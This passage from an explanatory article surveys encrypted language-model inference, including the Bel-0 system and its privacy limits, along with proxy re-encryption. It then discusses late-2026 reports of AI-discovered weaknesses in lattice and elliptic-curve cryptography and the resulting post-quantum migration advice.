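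A CKKS ciphertext allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row before the server has to bootstrap it. Squaring a number seven times uses seven of them, and a model repeats softmax and similar functions in every layer. Lim and colleagues say that bootstrapping often becomes the main bottleneck, and they describe two ways to ease this bottleneck. Some researchers replace these functions with simpler ones and retrain the model. Others keep the original model and look for better approximations and ways of packing the numbers.

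Lim and colleagues compare several systems that run BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018 that analyses text but doesn't write replies. On GPUs, Thor takes 602 seconds for one input and Tricycle about 101, both with the original model. Powerformer takes 344 seconds with a simplified, retrained version. MOAI and ARION take 284 and 225 seconds per input on average when they process many inputs together. Batching can put several people's inputs into one ciphertext, but those people then have to share a cryptographic key. If they share the secret key, each of them could decrypt the others' inputs.

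Researchers have also run text-generating models on encrypted data. *EncryptedLLM* describes a GPU implementation of a single pass through GPT-2. Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20 CKKS systems that ran language models with up to 8 billion parameters in *SoK*. They found that the approximations these systems use hardly affected accuracy, but that the models ran about 10,000 times slower than unencrypted ones. Only 20% of the implementations ran a standard, unmodified model while keeping the whole prompt encrypted.

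The last condition matters for Ana. Some systems encrypt only the private part of a prompt and process the rest in plaintext, which takes much less computation. That works well if she asks a general question and adds one cholesterol reading, but not if most of the prompt is her cardiologist's letter. It also saves less computation than one might expect, because any value the model calculates from an encrypted word and an unencrypted one must also be encrypted.

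### Bel-0

Writing a reply is harder than analysing a text, because the model produces one token at a time and needs each token to calculate the next. If the server sent every encrypted token back to Ana's laptop for decryption, the laptop would have to take part throughout. If the server does everything itself, it has to choose each token, look up that token's row in the table and store earlier calculations, all under encryption. Lim and colleagues still described this as an open challenge earlier in 2026.

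On 30 November 2026, Belfort, a company that grew out of a cryptography laboratory in Leuven, released Bel-0, a system that runs a language model on data while it stays encrypted. De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, calls it the first large language model to run entirely on encrypted data. Bel-0 runs Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Faisal (2026), in *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts*, reports that it uses CKKS with a stated security level of 128 bits and keeps the model's original parameters. The server chooses the next token under encryption.

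According to De Poorter, Bel-0 starts answering within five seconds and is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes. Belfort's *Current limitations* lists Bel-0's speed as 1.7 tokens per second, so a 100-token answer takes about a minute. Belfort recommends Bel-0 for jobs that can run overnight, such as classifying documents. An enclave can run a larger model at close to normal speed.

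Bel-0 can handle 513 tokens per request, and the prompt can use up to 128 of them, or roughly 100 English words. Ana's letter wouldn't fit, and a blood test with 20 results, each with a name, a value and a unit, might not either. She also couldn't ask a follow-up question, because each conversation consists of one prompt and one answer. Both limits exist because the encrypted calculations for earlier tokens take up GPU memory. Llama 3.1 8B also has far less knowledge and much weaker reasoning than the leading models of late 2026, as Belfort acknowledges.

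The size of the evaluation keys is a separate problem. Each secret key needs a set of about 45 gigabytes, which its owner has to upload once. At 100 megabits per second, that would take Ana an hour. A provider with a million such customers would have to store 45,000 terabytes of evaluation keys. After the upload, each request adds only about half a megabyte of traffic, or 1.4 megabytes if the server sends a 100-token answer one token at a time.

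Belfort avoided this in the public preview by giving all users the same secret key. It has also published the seed that generates the key, so Belfort and anyone who intercepts a question can decrypt it. On its demonstration page, Belfort tells visitors that only they can read the answer and suggests lab results as a sensitive topic to try, but it also warns them not to submit real sensitive data. The preview shows that the computation works but does not keep users' data private. Belfort says that testers have run the system with their own keys and that future releases will generate a separate key on each user's device.

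With separate keys, Belfort could not read Ana's question or the answer. It would still see her network address and the time and size of her request. She would also have to trust the software on her laptop, which has the plaintext and the secret key.

She also couldn't tell whether the server had run the right model. A dishonest provider could run a cheaper model, or one altered to give bad medical advice, and return the result as a valid ciphertext. Belfort points out that ordinary AI services don't prove which model they ran either. But a working enclave gives some evidence, because its attestation identifies the program.

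The preview also serves only one request at a time, which makes each answer expensive. Belfort estimates from its benchmarks that one B200 shared by several users could produce 2,800 tokens per dollar, or about 3.6 cents for a 100-token answer. Belfort plans to offer shared access in 2027, and De Poorter says dedicated hardware should make encrypted AI cheaper than running a model in-house by 2029.

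### Who can open the result

With individual keys, a Bel-0 answer stays under the user's key throughout. Key switching allows a result to be delivered to someone else. Because Cohen and colleagues' scheme supports both calculations on ciphertexts and re-encryption, a store could in principle average Ana's encrypted cholesterol readings and convert the result so that only her cardiologist could open it. Cohen and colleagues didn't test this. They chose their settings assuming that nobody would calculate with the re-encrypted data, and they left calculations by the intermediary for future work.

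*Impala* (2022) combines proxy re-encryption with computation on encrypted data in a system for running neural networks on private data. The client gives the cloud a switching key, which the cloud uses to convert encrypted results so that only a third party's secret key can decrypt them. The paper calls this third party the proxy, although the term usually refers to the party that performs the conversion. The cloud switches keys after multiplying the data by the model's parameters, because the multiplication would otherwise amplify the noise from switching. This order lets the cloud split the ciphertext into fewer, larger digits, which makes the conversion faster but noisier.

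The AI provider could also be the recipient. If Ana gave the provider's server a switching key from her secret key to the provider's own, the provider could convert her encrypted prompt or answer and read it. With the switching key and its own secret key, it could also decrypt Ana's secret key, as Bob did with the piece (664, 908), and then read everything encrypted under that key. The evaluation keys for ordinary FHE don't have this problem, since only Ana's secret key can decrypt them.

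Sharing decrypted results can also expose Ana's secret key. CKKS is approximate, so the decrypted numbers still contain some noise that depends on the key. Cohen and colleagues describe an attack by Li and Micciancio that recovers the key from such numbers in nearly the same way that Bob recovers it from a converted ciphertext. The remedy is again to add noise, this time before sharing the result.

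In functional encryption, whoever controls the master key can issue a secret key for one particular function. The holder of that key can read the function's output from a ciphertext, but not the plaintext. In Han, Han and Zhou's scheme, the output is a weighted sum, such as Ana's risk score. Unlike an FHE server, a provider with such a key could act on the score without asking her to decrypt anything. The protection depends on how many functions the provider gets keys for. With keys for 20 independent weighted sums of the same 20 blood values, it could solve for all 20 values. If the function were a language model that explains her results, the provider could read the explanation.

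Cohen and colleagues explain that fine-grained proxy re-encryption applies a similar restriction during conversion. The recipient gets an encryption of f(m) instead of m, where f is a function the owner has approved. Zhou and others published the first such scheme in 2023, which is CPA-secure and allows a single conversion. They followed it in 2024 with an HRA-secure version that allows repeated conversions. Neither paper includes an implementation, and Cohen and colleagues found that the suggested settings fall short of the security estimates in the homomorphic encryption standard.

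## Whether the underlying mathematics still holds

The security proofs for re-encryption and FHE show that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard. If the problem turns out to be easy, the proof gives Ana no assurance, even if the store is honest and she chose her labels carefully. In late 2026, AI companies reported a new attack on one family of these problems. They also reported weaknesses in cryptography that probably relies on the other family, but they have not described those weaknesses publicly.

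### Discrete logarithms and noisy equations

The 1998 scheme, the pairing schemes and Proton's email forwarding are secure only if nobody can find a discrete logarithm, which is the exponent a when g and g^a are known. Modern systems usually use points on an elliptic curve instead of remainders. On such a curve, the best published method for an ordinary computer takes about as many steps as the square root of the cycle's length, or about 2^126 steps for a cycle of length 2^252.

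Pairing schemes have to assume more than this. A typical assumption is that nobody can compute Z^(xyz) from g^x, g^y and g^z. Someone who could find discrete logarithms would break this assumption by getting x from g^x, pairing g^y with g^z to get Z^(yz), and raising the result to the power x. Pairing g with Ana's public key gives Z^a, so finding discrete logarithms in the second group would also reveal her secret key.

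A large quantum computer could find discrete logarithms quickly, using an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Nobody has built one large enough, but cryptographers have developed post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist such machines. Much of it uses lattices, as do FHE and the newer re-encryption schemes.

Lattice schemes rely on a problem called learning with errors (LWE), which Bai, Jangir and colleagues (2025), in *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem*, define in a few lines. There is a secret list of n numbers, s. The attacker gets many equations in those numbers, each slightly wrong because of added noise, and has to find s. Suppose the secret is (3, 5), the arithmetic is modulo 101, and the attacker sees

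17·s1 + 42·s2 ≈ 60

88·s1 + 9·s2 ≈ 5

The correct totals are 59 and 6, so each equation is off by only 1. But an attacker who treats the equations as exact gets (85, 56), which is far from the secret. An attacker can easily try every possible error when there are two equations, but there are far too many combinations to try when there are hundreds.

Storing all those random coefficients takes a lot of space, so practical systems use a structured version, Ring-LWE. It treats the numbers as coefficients of polynomials and uses a rule such as x² = −1 to keep the polynomials short. Multiplying 17 + 42x by the secret s1 + s2·x then gives two equations, with coefficients (17, −42) and (42, 17), from only two random numbers. With 1,024 unknowns, 1,024 random numbers replace about a million. The number of coefficients in each polynomial is the ring's degree. Module-LWE is an intermediate version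 whose secret consists of a few polynomials, the number of which is its rank.

The structure makes these schemes fast, but it also gives an attacker a pattern to exploit.

### Files that someone copies today

A break in the encryption ten years from now could still expose the files Ana stores today. Someone who copies her 200 encrypted files and their lockboxes can keep them until an attack becomes practical, then calculate her secret key from her public key and open every file. Changing her key later wouldn't prevent this, because the copies still have the old lockboxes. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose (Sabin, 2026, *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*).

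A cardiologist's letter may be sensitive for as long as Ana lives, so her archive needs encryption that lasts for decades. By contrast, an attacker generally needs to forge a signature while people still accept the old signatures.

The same risk applies to FHE, where the AI provider has the copies. If the provider kept Ana's encrypted requests, it could read them once somebody broke the scheme, even though it couldn't read them when it ran the model.

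### Anthropic's attack on structured lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published several papers on lattices, including a quantum attack that its unreleased AI models had found. Two weeks earlier, it had shared the results with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new group of independent cryptographers. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that three independent researchers confirmed the attack in theory.

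According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack solves some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE in quasi-polynomial time. For a fixed rank, the number of steps grows as n^(O(log n)), where n is the ring's degree. This is much slower than the exponential growth cryptographers had expected. The table compares the two patterns, taking the exponent to be exactly log₂ n.

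| Ring degree, n | n^(log n) | 2^n |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^64 | 2^256 |
| 1,024 | 2^100 | 2^1,024 |
| 4,096 | 2^144 | 2^4,096 |

The real attack needs vastly more computation than the middle column shows, because the O notation hides large constants. CIRG used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it would need against ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which is for signatures. Both are standards from the US standards institute NIST. Even under assumptions that favour the attacker, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break the smallest version of either. Older attacks need far less computation than the new one, but they are still far from feasible.

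The computation required also rises very steeply with the rank. Both standards keep the degree at 256 and add polynomials to increase security, so the speed-up doesn't apply to them as it would if they used larger rings. Before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, though he expected the algorithm to be impractical. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes a later update in which Aaronson says the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether somebody can reduce the computation needed for higher ranks.

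Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better attack against any mainstream lattice system using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack against unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence in their favour but expects the new attack to improve soon. NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

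CIRG also reports in a footnote that OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. The hypothesis said that 3-SAT, a well-known logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Researchers have since used the refutation to design slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices, meaning that the exponent in the running time grows a little more slowly than n. These attacks run on ordinary computers rather than quantum ones. CIRG doesn't estimate how much computation they would need against a real system.

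### Larger rings in FHE

FHE needs a large modulus to leave room for noise. Bai and colleagues give a formula for the computation that known classical attacks on LWE require, which rises with the number of unknowns and falls as the modulus grows relative to the noise. If the noise is tiny, doubling the number of digits in the modulus roughly halves the exponent in that amount of computation. The designer then needs about twice as many unknowns for the same security, which is why FHE uses polynomials with thousands of coefficients. NIST's lattice standards use polynomials of degree 256, 512 or 1,024, according to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

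Anthropic's speed-up applies as the degree grows, which raises the question of whether FHE is in more danger than ML-KEM. CIRG's assessment doesn't discuss FHE, and its cost estimate covers only the two NIST standards. Ryan writes that an attack's success also depends heavily on the modulus, the size of the errors and the rank, so the danger to FHE can't be judged from the degree alone.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells FHE products. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues that the attack would need astronomical resources to threaten systems deployed today. She advises designers to choose settings that can withstand AI-driven improvements in attacks, but she doesn't say which settings those are for FHE.

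Cryptographers have said that FHE depends on LWE. *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption* bases its recommended parameters on how hard LWE is. In April 2024, Yilei Chen claimed a fast quantum algorithm for LWE with certain parameters. Smart, in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*, listed FHE among the methods built on LWE, and Aaronson, in *That IACR preprint*, wrote that a full quantum break of LWE would destroy FHE along with much else. Chen's algorithm turned out to have a flaw, but FHE still depends on LWE.

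Lattice re-encryption schemes use their own degrees, moduli and noise, and those with noise flooding need an especially large modulus. NIST's confidence in ML-KEM therefore doesn't automatically extend to the scheme by Cohen and colleagues or the one by Yin and colleagues.

### The December warnings

On 2 December, the NSA urged the owners, operators and suppliers of US national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA and two other US agencies also said the discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat". Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle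 backed the faster move in a statement the same day.

At first it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice papers. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the next day that they did not. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying the discovery is new and valid, but that "there is no immediate threat". He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

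Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave a few more details on 5 December. Each company was testing unreleased models when it discovered, independently of the other, that some encryption methods in use online are weaker than people thought. A software patch can't fix this, because the problem lies in the mathematics itself. The discoveries don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

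Neither the companies nor the agencies have said which algorithms are affected, how the attacks work, what resources they require or exactly when the models found them. Whitehouse also declined to say whether the threat involves quantum computers.

Cryptographers have tried to infer the rest from the NSA's wording. The agency tells organisations to look for several unapproved methods, including most elliptic curves and "pairing-based cryptography". Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA still accepts RSA, an older public-key system, and the larger curve P-384 as stopgaps. Valsorda also thinks the attack works on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would not be so urgent without progress in building quantum computers.

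His reading is mathematically plausible. If a new method cut the exponent in the number of attack steps by 40%, for example, breaking a 256-bit curve would take about 2^77 steps instead of 2^128, and breaking P-384 would take about 2^115 instead of 2^192. But Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, points out that the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and large RSA keys, so the list would probably look the same without any new attack. The list therefore doesn't prove that such an attack exists.

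Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said he had been briefed but couldn't share all the details. In a remark quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), he advised assuming that the warning covers anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. This is broader than Valsorda's conclusion, and Prince has seen information that Valsorda apparently hasn't. But his advice doesn't confirm that RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography is broken.

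### If elliptic curves fail

Most of the re-encryption schemes Ana might use rely on elliptic curves, with or without pairings. Anyone who could find discrete logarithms on her curve could calculate her secret key from her public key, without help from Bob or the store. Splitting the re-encryption key among ten proxies would not prevent this. With her secret key, the attacker could also open the non-convertible encryption in the 2005 pairing scheme.

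Labels would fail in the same way. The key-aggregate scheme of Chen and colleagues depends on attackers not knowing the number missing from Ana's published list, and an attacker who could calculate x from g^x could compute that number.

Pairing schemes also have fewer stopgaps. An ordinary system can switch to P-384 for now, but a pairing needs a specially constructed curve, and P-384 isn't one. Valsorda notes that most pairing systems use groups of about 256 bits, even when the curve's name suggests a larger number. Proton's forwarding doesn't use pairings, but its curve, Curve25519, is one of those he suspects.

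Nobody has published an attack on these schemes, but it would be hard to justify choosing one now for medical records that have to stay secret for 30 years.

The warnings are less worrying for the files themselves. The NSA's list covers methods for agreeing on keys, signing data and issuing certificates. That group includes Ana's lockboxes but not the AES encryption on her files.

### Replacing the lockboxes

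NIST's lattice standards cover key agreement (ML-KEM) and signatures (ML-DSA and FN-DSA), but not re-encryption. Someone who wants post-quantum re-encryption has to use a research scheme or a library such as OpenFHE, with no standard that specifies safe settings. Even Proton, which uses re-encryption routinely, can't yet combine it with its new post-quantum keys.

Direct wrapping is easier to upgrade because it needs only ordinary public-key encryption. Ana's laptop and the AI provider can use ML-KEM to agree on a secret key, and the laptop can then encrypt the three data keys with it.

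Whichever method she uses, she may have to replace it again. Sabin explains that "cryptographic agility" means being able to swap out an algorithm quickly when someone finds a weakness. According to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), the NSA advises that this is no less important than the strength of the algorithm, because equipment bought today may rely on the same cryptography for years. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) also makes it part of the move to post-quantum systems.

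CIRG also encourages hybrids, which combine two methods from different areas of mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. These are different from the hybrid encryption Ana uses for her files. A hybrid of ML-KEM and Curve25519 is already widely available in web browsers. Each of the published re-encryption schemes described so far relies on a single family of mathematical problems.

Re-encryption can't make this replacement by itself. The 1998 scheme can move Ana's lockboxes from one of her keys to another, but both keys rely on the same kind of mathematics. To move to a lattice scheme, she would have to open all 200 lockboxes with her old secret key and relock the data keys under the new scheme. The data keys total only 3.2 kilobytes, so her laptop could do this in moments without touching the files. The larger job is changing the software at the store and at every recipient, and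 issuing new re-encryption keys for the grants she wants to keep. She should also have the store delete the old lockboxes.
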